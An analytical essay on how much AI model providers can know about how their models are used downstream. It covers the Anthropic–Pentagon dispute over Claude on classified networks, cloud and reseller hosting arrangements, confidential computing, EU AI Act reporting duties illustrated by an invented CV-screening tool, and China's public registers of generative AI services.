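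The two statements can also both be true, since Anthropic had indirect sources of information. Palantir could tell it about uses of Claude at their check-ins. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model with prompts that mimic real applications. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, which may reveal something about planned uses. Some customers also ask for permission. Albergotti mentions that Anthropic turned down contractors for federal law enforcement who wanted to use Claude for tasks including surveillance of US citizens. But a contractor that means to break the rules is unlikely to ask first, so such conversations justify much less confidence than they seem to.

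Access to the prompts would have helped, but perhaps less than expected, because a request to compare two satellite images might be the same in a training exercise and in a raid.

On a closed network, the model's training is the only one of Anthropic's technical safeguards that can still prevent a use. Claude can refuse a request that nobody at Anthropic will see. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged more suitable access. Refusals also depend on inference, because Claude has to judge from the text alone who is asking and why.

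In an April 2026 order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic answered that it had no back door, the majority replied that the company still shapes each new version through training. Anthropic therefore has considerable influence over the model before delivery but almost no information about how it is used afterwards.

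The two courts reached opposite results under different laws. The California court set aside one supply chain designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

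### The customers had to look for Claude too

The government's attempt to remove Claude showed that downstream users didn't fully know where it was being used either. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Trade associations for government contractors told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members faced a "compliance crisis" and had no clear guidance on what to do about products that already included work produced with Claude's help.

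The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Claude entirely instead of examining "every possible use of Claude by each of the Department's prime contractors", which it thought would cause delay, expense and uncertainty. That inquiry would have been much easier if the Pentagon had kept a reliable list of these uses. Palantir presumably knew what it had built, but other contractors also used Claude, so perhaps no single organisation could have listed all the military applications.

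This is a problem for a provider that plans to fill gaps in its telemetry by asking customers. The Pentagon could have answered honestly and still omitted a logistics tool whose maker had added Claude six months earlier.

### Who holds the text

Civilian customers can also buy access to a model through another company. Larkfield, which makes the clinic's appointment assistant, could buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through a large cloud company. Amazon sells access to several companies' models through a service called Bedrock, and Google and Microsoft have similar services. What Anthropic can see depends heavily on who runs the computers Claude runs on.

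On Bedrock, Amazon runs its own copy of Claude in accounts that Anthropic can't access, so Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts or logs. Google also hosts Claude on its own infrastructure. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and doesn't make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. But when it began selling Claude through the same catalogue in November 2025, customers' prompts went to Anthropic's servers.

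A customer can also buy directly from the provider and sign a zero-data-retention agreement. The provider then doesn't store prompts or answers after returning the answer, except where, for example, the law requires it. The model still has to process the text, so the provider can run an automatic classifier at that moment and keep the result. But if the provider learns in June that an odd phrase is a sign of misuse, it can't search May's requests for that phrase.

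The table shows the usual arrangements for commercial services as of late 2025, along with the classified arrangement the court described. Individual contracts can differ.

| Route | Who holds the text | Who holds the metadata | Who knows the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | The provider, for a limited time | The provider | The provider knows the integrator |
| Provider's own API with zero data retention | The provider only while it answers | The provider | The provider knows the integrator |
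| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon while it answers | Amazon | Amazon; Anthropic asks new customers about their use |
| Claude on Google's cloud | Google while it answers | Google | Google |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft, which may keep some to check for abuse | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude through Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic and Microsoft | Microsoft, which sends the bill |
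| Claude Gov on a classified network | The Pentagon and its contractors | The Pentagon and its contractors, including the risk scores | The Pentagon and its contractors; Anthropic knows its partners |

In every row, the integrator can also keep its own copy of the text. Even if Anthropic stored nothing, Larkfield could store every conversation for a year, and an investigator might be able to get them from Larkfield.

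When a cloud company hosts the model, the company that handles the text often didn't make the safety case. Amazon has its own rules against abuse and automatic checks, but it has no particular reason to find out whether a receptionist reviews the clinic's bookings. If Anthropic's safety case relies on that review, Anthropic has a reason to find out but doesn't have the text.

Bedrock partly makes up for this with a form where Anthropic requires first-time Claude customers to say what they plan to do with it. If Larkfield writes "appointment booking for medical clinics", that describes the product better than metadata could. But the answer may be vague, or out of date a year later when Larkfield adds a tool for repeat prescriptions.

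Anthropic's Economic Index samples only first-party traffic, so it leaves out customers on Bedrock and Google's cloud. If hospitals, banks and government agencies buy through cloud companies more often than software start-ups do, the published figures understate the uses where mistakes are most serious.

### Forty applications in one account

A reseller can hide the differences between customers even when the provider can read everything. OpenRouter publishes data about its customers' apps, but most resellers simply combine many customers' requests and pay one bill. A large company does much the same when all its departments share an account.

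Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence contractor runs 40 applications through one account and sends 100,000 requests a day. Thirty-nine do office work such as summarising maintenance reports and drafting contracts. The other helps officers choose targets and makes 200 requests a day, or 0.2% of the total. If the provider reads a random sample of 1,000 requests, it should find about two from the targeting application, but there is a 14% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) that it finds none. A summary of the account would probably describe an office assistant for the defence industry, because that description fits 99.8% of the requests.

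The provider could do better by grouping requests by system prompt before sampling, then reading a few from each group. It would have about 40 groups, and the targeting application would be as visible as the others. But this works only if the contractor passes on the system prompts unchanged and the provider is allowed to read them.

Combining applications in one account also makes enforcement less precise. If the provider objects to the targeting application and closes the account, it stops the maintenance reports as well. Albergotti describes a related fear among military planners that they might rely on a company like Palantir and discover during an operation that one of its suppliers' rules forbids the use. Separate accounts would help both sides, because the provider could block one application without interrupting the rest. But they would also show the provider how many applications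 there were and how much each was used, which a military customer may not want to reveal.

### What confidential computing would hide

Zero data retention is a promise, and the customer has to trust the provider to keep it. Confidential computing replaces part of that trust with a technical barrier. A processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware then issues an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program running in the protected area. Larkfield's software checks the attestation and encrypts the patient's message with a key that only that program can use. The model processes the message inside the protected area, and the program encrypts the answer before sending it back.

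If Anthropic ran Claude this way for Larkfield, Anthropic's employees couldn't read the cough message, even while the model was answering it. They also couldn't read the system prompt, tool schemas or tool calls. They would see only metadata, such as the account and the approximate size of each request, which would make an unfamiliar product hard to identify.

Confidential computing can still allow some checks. The provider could place a misuse classifier inside the protected area and let only its verdict out. Customers could confirm from the attestation that the classifier was there and, if the provider published the code, see exactly what information it released. This would be much more open than the hidden mark in Claude Code. But nobody at the provider could read the text that triggered an alarm to check whether it was a false alarm.

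Claude Gov's monitor works a little like this, except that Anthropic doesn't get the verdicts. The same technology could also protect the provider by letting it run a model on another company's machines without letting that company copy it.

### Secrecy and the provider's rules

Customers have good reasons to keep their text from a model provider. A clinic must protect its patients' health information, and a law firm its clients' secrets. A military's prompts from the hours before a raid could reveal the target and the time, and sending copies to an AI company would give spies another place to look for them.

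Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, so the law wouldn't necessarily have prevented a few of its employees from seeing some of this material. But a clearance doesn't entitle a supplier to read everything its customer writes.

Military officials also told Albergotti that suppliers have no role in dictating how the Pentagon uses technology during operations. Albergotti compares Anthropic with a fighter jet maker, which might warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain force but doesn't demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison is fair as an argument about who should make military decisions, but it works less well for safety, because Anthropic may never learn of a wrong summary from Claude, whereas a jet breaking up in the air is hard to miss.

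A provider can argue that if it can't check whether a customer follows a rule, it has to trust the customer. Anthropic's policy barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. If a unit had broken either rule on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak or a newspaper. Until then, it would have kept believing that its assumptions about military use were correct.

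Some of the Pentagon's objections concern a provider's control over operations rather than its visibility into them. According to Reuters, the D.C. Circuit's majority worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A provider can't stop an operation by reading its logs a month later, but it can refuse to renew the contract if it dislikes what it reads, so control and visibility are hard to separate completely. A report that Anthropic had asked about a raid was enough to alarm the Pentagon.

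One possible compromise would use the risk scores that Claude Gov already records. Cleared inspectors could read the highest-scoring prompts and tell Anthropic once a year how many had broken its rules. Anthropic would learn whether its policy was working without the Pentagon having to reveal any operation. The reliability of the count would depend on how well the monitor detects forbidden uses and whether the inspectors were independent of the units they were checking. Neither side would have to agree to this, and a law modelled on the EU AI Act wouldn't compel them, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

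## The EU AI Act: who must tell whom what

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to disclose some facts about their AI products that a model provider would otherwise have to infer. It covers products much more ordinary than military software. Recruitment is a good test case because a tool that screens job applications can do serious harm and often involves companies in several countries.

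Suppose a Munich software firm called Lindau sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, using a language model accessed through a US company's API. A parcel company in Hamburg uses the tool to fill 2,000 jobs a year. For its safety case, the US company would want to know that its model ranks job applicants, and whether a recruiter ever looks at those ranked near the bottom. The Act requires these companies to report a great deal to one another, to applicants and to public authorities, but hardly any of it has to reach the US company.

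### Two kinds of provider

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, includes the definitions in Article 3. A "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The US company is therefore a model provider, and Lindau is a system provider. Lindau is also a "downstream provider", the Act's term for an integrator. The parcel company is a deployer.

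When the Act requires a deployer to inform "the provider" of a problem with a high-risk system, this is the provider of the system, Lindau. The US company would be that provider only if it had built the CV tool itself.

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, so being based in the US doesn't exempt the company. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it.

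Most of the reporting duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that usually count as high-risk, including recruitment. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, lists CV screening first among its workplace examples. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only minor tasks, but not those that profile people, and it is hard to rank applicants without profiling them. The classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", which Lindau sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The US company has no part in that decision and may not hear about it.

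The Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If Lindau made a separate version to help an army choose soldiers for missions, that version would probably be exempt, but the Act would still apply to the one in Hamburg. The exemption concerns AI systems, so a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties as a model provider.

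### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the law on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

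The main effect was to delay some duties more than others. The US company's duty to document its model for integrators has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers since 2 August 2026, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. But the parcel company's duties as a deployer don't begin until 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

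It is less clear when Lindau has to start reporting serious incidents. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, presumably because the delay doesn't formally cover that chapter. But the duty concerns only high-risk systems, and most rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027, so an authority would probably struggle to enforce it before then. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after sale.

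At the end of 2026, the US company must already supply Lindau with information, but the parcel company's duty to report problems does not start for another year.

The Omnibus left the articles on deployers' duties, registration, model documentation and systemic risk unchanged. It changed Article 25, on relations between companies in the supply chain, and simplified some paperwork. It also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also develops the underlying model. If the US company sold its own CV tool, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, and would receive incident reports about the tool. Because Lindau makes the tool, a national authority supervises it.

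### The duties, from sender to recipient

| Article | Sender | Recipient | Content | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(b) | US company | Integrators | What the model can and can't do, and how to build on it | An integrator intends to use the model |
| 25(4) | US company and Lindau | Each other | A written agreement on the information and help Lindau needs | The model goes into a high-risk system |
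| 49(1) | Lindau | Public EU database | The tool's name, purpose, operating logic and instructions | Before Lindau sells the tool |
| 26(7) | Parcel company | Affected workers and their representatives | That a high-risk system will affect them | Before use at the workplace |
| 26(11) | Parcel company | Applicants | That a high-risk system helps decide about them | Use of the system in such decisions |
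| 72 | Parcel company and other sources | Lindau | Data on the tool's performance | Throughout the tool's life |
| 26(5) | Parcel company | Lindau first, then the authority | Serious incidents | As soon as it identifies one |
| 73 | Lindau | National authority, which tells the Commission | Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or sooner in some cases |
| 52(1) | US company | Commission | That its model meets the test for systemic risk | Within two weeks |
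| 55(1)(c) | US company, if its model poses systemic risk | AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

The US company sends information in four of the ten rows. It receives information only in the second row, where it signs an agreement whose stated purpose is to help Lindau.

### Documents for customers the provider may never meet

Article 53 requires the US company to write documentation for integrators and keep it up to date. According to the amended official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the documentation should give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

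Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, its licence, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the software an integrator needs, and the kind and origin of the training data. The US company must also describe the types of AI systems that integrators *can* build the model into. It could meet that requirement by writing "business software, including recruitment tools", without knowing whether any such tool existed. Annex XI, which covers the fuller file that the AI Office may request, also requires the company to describe possible integrations, not actual ones.

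The US company doesn't have to know who reads the documents, either. It must make them available to firms that intend to integrate the model, and it can largely do that by putting them on its website. The documents must include its acceptable use policy. If that policy requires human review of hiring decisions, Lindau will see the rule, but the US company won't find out whether Lindau follows it.

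### The written agreement

Article 25(4) comes closest to giving the US company a way to learn about the CV tool. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any part of it must sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The original list of parts included AI systems, tools, services and components. The Omnibus added "AI model", which removed any doubt that the US company and Lindau need such an agreement. The European Commission's *Article 25* shows the amended wording.

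The agreement exists to let Lindau comply with the Act. The article doesn't require Lindau to describe its product to the US company, say how many employers use it, or pass on complaints. In practice, the two companies would struggle to decide what information a CV tool needs without mentioning CVs, but a large model provider is unlikely to negotiate with every customer. It could instead put a standard clause in its terms of service for anyone who builds a high-risk system. Lindau would accept the clause with a click, and the companies would have their written agreement without the US company knowing that the clause had ever applied.

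The US company could also keep the high-risk clauses out of its ordinary terms and make customers request them. Each request would then identify an integrator building a high-risk system. The request form could include a question about the system's purpose, much like the one Anthropic asks new Claude customers on Amazon Bedrock. The Act doesn't entitle the company to an answer, but Article 25 doesn't stop it from making the answer a condition of the agreement. Some integrators would skip the form to save time or because they hadn't realised that their product was high-risk.

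Article 25 also covers a change of purpose. Suppose a recruiter at a small bakery chain pastes job applications into a general office assistant and has it rank them. If this counts as changing the assistant's intended purpose so that it becomes a high-risk system, the chain becomes the provider of that system, with all of Lindau's duties. The assistant's maker is then no longer the provider of that system, and may not have known that it was.

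The maker must then cooperate with the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this can include technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the maker owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its assistant into a high-risk system. One sentence in its terms is enough, and that sentence also removes the bakery's best reason to contact the maker. The bakery may not realise that it has become a provider, in which case it won't register the system or report incidents.

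### A fault in the ranking

To see how the reporting duties apply to a failure, suppose that in spring 2028 a recruiter at the parcel company notices that applicants who took long parental leave rarely reach the top half of the list.

*Article 26* of the AI Act requires the parcel company, as the employer, to monitor the tool according to Lindau's instructions, assign human oversight to competent people, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform Lindau first, then any importer or distributor and the authority.

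A "serious incident" can be a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as a death or injury, if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to it. Ranking applicants lower for taking parental leave could well break the EU's rules against sex discrimination, so this case would probably qualify.

Lindau then has to report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets an outer limit of 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which can mean unlawful harm to people in at least two other EU countries. If the same fault also harms applicants to employers in Austria and France who use Lindau's tool, Lindau might have two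 days instead of 15.

The authority has to pass the report to the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, and notify the Commission immediately. Within a few weeks, the recruiter's observation could therefore reach Lindau, a German authority, an equality body and the Commission, but none of them has to tell the US company.

The US company might still learn about the application from a support request. Lindau has to investigate and take corrective action, and the fault could lie in its prompt, its scoring code, the parcel company's job description or the model. If Lindau suspects the model, it can ask the US company for the help their agreement provides.

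But Lindau may find a quicker fix. It could add an instruction to ignore career breaks, confirm that the ranking improves, and close the case. The US company would have the new instruction somewhere among millions of system prompts, with no sign that a serious incident had led to it. Other integrators' tools might have the same fault.

The US company could also damage the investigation without knowing. Until it has informed the authority, Lindau may not alter its system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But Lindau doesn't control the model, which is the most important part of that system. If the US company retired that version of the model the same week, nobody could rerun the old rankings. The parcel company's logs would show what the tool did, but might not be enough to explain why.

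The routine monitoring under Article 72 has the same gap. Lindau must actively collect data, from employers or other sources, on how its tool performs throughout the tool's life. A good monitoring system would give Lindau most of the information the US company lacks, such as how many employers use the tool, how they use its rankings, and what mistakes they find. The monitoring plan goes into the technical documentation that authorities can inspect, but Lindau doesn't have to send the plan or the data to the US company.

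Article 26 helps the US company even if the company never receives a notice. Once the rules apply, every employer that uses a high-risk system in the EU must assign competent people to oversee it. This gives the company a better reason to assume that somebody checks the rankings than anything in the API traffic does. But some employers will break the rule, and others will appoint someone who approves every list without reading it. The company also can't rely on the rule until it knows which of its customers' products are high-risk.

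### The public database

Before Lindau sells the tool, it must register itself and the tool in an EU database, most of which the public can search. The main items Annex VIII requires are Lindau's name and contact details, the tool's trade name and intended purpose, the data the tool uses, its operating logic, its status, the EU countries where it is available, and its instructions for use.

The list has no field for the underlying model. Lindau might mention the model in its description of the operating logic or in the instructions, but it doesn't have to. A researcher could therefore use the database to count the CV tools on the European market, but couldn't tell how many of them run on a particular company's model. If that model turned out to have a fault, an authority couldn't search the database for the affected tools.

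Lindau does have to record this information in its technical documentation, which an authority can demand. Annex IV requires the documentation to describe any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms, and now somewhat larger ones, use a simplified form that the Commission will design, so Lindau's documentation may be shorter than a large company's. If the form has no line for the underlying model, the documentation may become less useful for tracing that model.

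The database would still help the US company, which could look up each of its account holders by name and find that Lindau has registered a CV-screening tool. This would be an unusually easy way to identify applications, and the entry would include a description that Lindau is legally required to keep up to date. The lookup would fail if Lindau bought its model access through a cloud company, and the result would be misleading if Lindau used the US company's model only for customer support and ran the CV tool on another model.

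Most employers don't appear in the database, because only public authorities, EU bodies and those acting for them have to register their use of a high-risk system. If Hamburg's city government used Lindau's tool, its entry would link to Lindau's, so anybody could see that the city used it. The parcel company doesn't have to register its use. A large part of the database isn't public, as systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally instead.

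Firms that judge their Annex III system not to be high-risk under the Article 6(3) exemption must also register. The Omnibus kept this rule but shortened the form, which must still identify the system. The European Parliament and Council call the registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The registrations could be especially useful to a model provider, since some of these firms will have judged their own products too leniently.

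### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Providers of the most powerful models have extra duties. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the supply chain. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The leading US companies' models are well above that threshold.

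Under Article 55, their providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or *using* the models. They must also track serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office. Both duties would be much easier to fulfil if providers knew the applications, but the article does not require Lindau or the parcel company to supply this information.

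The Commission's guidance hasn't connected the two reporting systems so far. In September 2025 the Commission published a draft on incidents in high-risk systems and invited comments (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) describes the aims as early warning for the authorities and clear accountability for the systems' providers. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, pointed out that the draft didn't address the similar duty of model providers under Article 55, and advised companies with both duties to align their reports. That advice doesn't help in the CV example, where Lindau has one duty and the US company has the other.

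The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on the model provider's side. Providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. That chapter covers models with systemic risk, and several of its measures depend on knowing how the models are used downstream.

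Measure 3.5 commits signatories to monitor their models after release and gather information about the models' capabilities, tendencies and effects. Its examples of suitable methods include feedback from end users, incident forms, conversations with affected groups, searches of public forums and software repositories, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs and metadata. Anthropic's traffic studies and the AI Security Institute's census of public tools use similar methods. A signatory that sells products built on its own model must monitor the model in those products. For other companies' products, it can choose among methods that mostly rely on inference or voluntary cooperation.

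Measure 7.1 goes further by requiring each signatory to send the AI Office a report on the model before release. The report must describe how people have used the model and how the signatory expects them to use it. Under Measure 7.6, a material change in the model's use, or in the systems that integrate it, can be a reason to update the report. An appendix also lists human oversight and the number of people who use systems containing the model among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories therefore have to form a view on the matters that are hardest to infer from their telemetry.

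Measures 9.1 to 9.4 deal with serious incidents. Under Measure 9.1, signatories look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers, and help downstream providers and users report them, for example by telling them where to send a report. Measure 9.2 lists what the signatory tells the AI Office, to the best of its knowledge, including the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it. The deadlines in Measure 9.3 resemble those in the Act and start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. If Lindau never contacts the US company, the deadlines may never start. Measure 9.4 covers how long the signatory keeps its records.

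The US company could easily improve its chances of being told by putting a link to a reporting form in the documents it must provide under Article 53. Lindau would see the link but wouldn't have to use it. A firm that has just reported itself to an authority for discrimination may not want to tell its supplier too, especially if the supplier could cut off its access.

### What the AI Office can demand

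The AI Office can ask the US company for the documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance (Article 91). If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model, including through the API (Article 92). It can also request that the company reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market (Article 93). Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for model providers at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

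The AI Office could probably use these powers to find out what a provider knows about downstream use, because a provider can't assess the risks of use without knowing something about it. But the US company can only hand over what it has, which for most customers would be the kind of estimate Anthropic publishes, perhaps with account names attached. The AI Office's broader powers to investigate AI systems, including inspections, generally cover only the systems it supervises, such as those from the model's own developer, which don't include Lindau's tool.

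If a German authority investigating the CV tool can't get the information it needs about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant. Here too, the information goes to the people dealing with the application.

The Commission is the only organisation that should receive reports on both tools and models. National authorities notify it of incidents in tools like Lindau's, and its AI Office receives incident reports and risk assessments from model providers. If the reports on tools name the model, the AI Office could notice a fault shared by several tools built on it and question the provider. Otherwise, it would have to ask each authority to find out which model the tool uses.

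### Counting business users

The Act makes the number of customers legally relevant when the Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The Commission can do so even if the model's training fell below the computing threshold. One criterion in Annex XIII is the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end users. Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't trigger designation automatically, because the Commission weighs these criteria together with others.

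The model provider can estimate the number of business users from accounts and billing countries, but that number is a poor measure of reach. Suppose Lindau sells its tool to 300 employers, which use it to rank 500,000 applicants a year. Lindau counts as one business user, and the applicants aren't registered with the provider. But 10,000 freelancers who each opened an account and tried the model once would satisfy the presumption.

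Resale makes business users harder to count, and Annex XIII doesn't specify with whom they must be registered. If a European start-up sells its model mostly through a large cloud company, it may not know that it has passed 10,000 business users. It also has little reason to ask, because designation would bring extra duties.

The problem is limited because the most capable models already exceed the computing threshold, however many customers they have. The customer count matters mainly for smaller models that become very popular. These models are cheap to run, so integrators may well build them into many products.

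### Three ways to close the gap

No article of the Act entitles the US company to learn that its model ranks job applicants, and the public database doesn't provide this information. The EU could change this through contracts, the database or incident reports. These options differ in cost and in who would object to them.

The AI Office can already recommend voluntary template terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. The Omnibus added AI models to the sentence in Article 25 about written agreements but not to the one about template terms, though that sentence covers "components", which could include models. These terms could require Lindau to tell the US company which Annex III category its tool falls under, what the tool is for, and whether a person reviews its output before anyone acts on it, and to report any changes. Lindau has to record most of this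 for other purposes, so sending it would take minutes.

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle here than they appear. The database will make the tool's purpose public anyway, and Lindau wouldn't have to reveal its prompts or scoring method, most of which the US company already receives. The article's trade secret protection refers to other paragraphs, not to the written agreement, so the two companies would have to add a confidentiality clause to it.

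The greater difficulty is that both sides may prefer not to discuss how the model is used. Lindau might worry that the US company would ask awkward questions or raise its prices, and the US company might worry about having to act on the answers. After a scandal, a provider that knew its model was ranking job applicants and did nothing would look worse than one that hadn't known. Voluntary terms would probably spread only among providers that want the facts for their own safety cases, unless the AI Office treated the terms as part of a proper risk assessment.

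If the database had a model field, Lindau would enter the name of the general-purpose model that its tool uses. The US company could then search for its own name and get a list of registered high-risk systems, including those whose makers buy access through a cloud company. Authorities and researchers could use the same list.

Lindau might object that competitors who knew both which model it uses and the instructions for use might find the product easier to copy. The EU could address this by showing the field only to authorities and the model provider concerned, much as it already restricts entries on policing and migration. This would protect Lindau but make the database less useful to researchers.

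The objection about burden has more political support. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only bought time. Somebody with that view would see another field as a step in the wrong direction. The field would add only one line to the documents Lindau must prepare, and Lindau already has to record its use of outside models. But critics can fairly answer that every requirement looks tiny by itself. The field could also need frequent updates, because some integrators switch models every week to save money. Listing all the models a tool may use, without version numbers, would avoid most of that work.

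The Commission can amend the lists of model documentation in Annexes XI and XII by itself. Articles 49 and 71 give it no such power over the database fields in Annex VIII, so adding a field for the model would probably require another amendment to the Act. The EU has just finished amending the Act to simplify it and may not want to reopen the question soon.

**Copied incident notices.** When Lindau reported a serious incident, it would send the US company a copy of the parts that concern the model. This option would reveal the fewest applications, because the US company would learn about a tool only after a serious incident, but it might still improve safety the most.

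Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 firms sell recruitment tools that run on the same model, and an update makes the model slightly harsher on CVs with career breaks. Over the next month, ten of the firms each report one case of discrimination. A single case could have several causes, and many of the firms would blame their own prompts. The US company would have ten notices about the same version of its model, compared with perhaps one in an ordinary month, and could start testing for the fault immediately.

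Data protection law would limit what the notices could contain, since the Act doesn't override it. An incident report may include an applicant's name, health or family situation. The US company would need only the model version, the dates, the type of error and, ideally, an invented CV that reproduces the error. Removing the personal details would take some care, because a description such as "the only applicant with a doctorate in Old Norse" could identify someone even without their name.

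The most serious objection is that incident notices could help the US company compete with Lindau. Many model providers also sell finished products, and the US company might be planning its own CV tool. From the notices, it would learn which employers Lindau serves, what they complain about and where Lindau's tool is weak. A contract could limit the US company to using the notices for safety, but Lindau would find it hard to prove a breach. The problem already exists, because the US company receives Lindau's prompts and knows how fast its traffic is growing, but the notices would add information about customers' experience with the tool.

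Sending the notices through the AI Office would reduce this risk. National authorities already have to notify the Commission of serious incidents. The AI Office could group the reports by model and tell the US company that recruitment tools built on a particular version had produced ten cases of discrimination against people with career breaks. It wouldn't have to name Lindau or the parcel company. This would take longer than sending the US company a copy directly, and the AI Office would need enough staff to read the reports. If the US company needed more detail to find the fault, the AI Office could ask Lindau whether it was willing to talk.

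## Public registers that list applications

In China, companies must publicly disclose which generative model some of their products use. The EU's database has no field for this information. In the United States, federal agencies publish yearly lists of their own AI uses. A model provider could compare the Chinese and American lists with its traffic to check how often its inferences are right. But both lists omit a large share of applications, and entries in the American list may not identify the model.

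### Registration in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China's interim measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), took effect in August 2023 and set the basic rules for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must normally complete a full filing with the regulator. An application that directly calls an already filed model, through an API or otherwise, can use a lighter procedure, registration with the local internet regulator.

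The Cyberspace Administration of China's November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), has the newest figures and display rules. Once an application is live, its maker should display the model's name and a filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Unlike OpenRouter's customers, who can choose whether to name their apps, Chinese integrators covered by this rule can't opt out of disclosure.

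The regulator can also test the product instead of relying on the company's description. According to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, applicants submit details of the API, their privacy policy, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. They also supply two kinds of test account, one with the extra content moderation switched on and one without it. Applicants for registration don't have to submit the safety assessment report that a full filing requires.

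Both lists have grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) give the earlier totals:

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

There are fewer registered applications than filed services, which is odd because one model can support thousands of products. The number is lower partly because many applications are exempt. The interim measures don't apply to companies or research institutions that use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so an insurer's internal claims system doesn't appear in the registers. A public product may also be exempt if it has no real potential to influence opinion or mobilise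 people. If Larkfield sold its appointment assistant to clinics in Shanghai, it could reasonably argue that rescheduling visits has no such potential.

Other companies may not have registered. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against several kinds of AI violation, including failure to file or register, weak moderation and missing labels on AI-generated content. By July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That is about 15 times the number of registered applications, but the regulator gave no breakdown by violation, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the total. Huawei added a check for filings to its app store during the campaign. The check may catch unregistered apps more reliably than inspections do, but it can't catch products that people use through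 a website.

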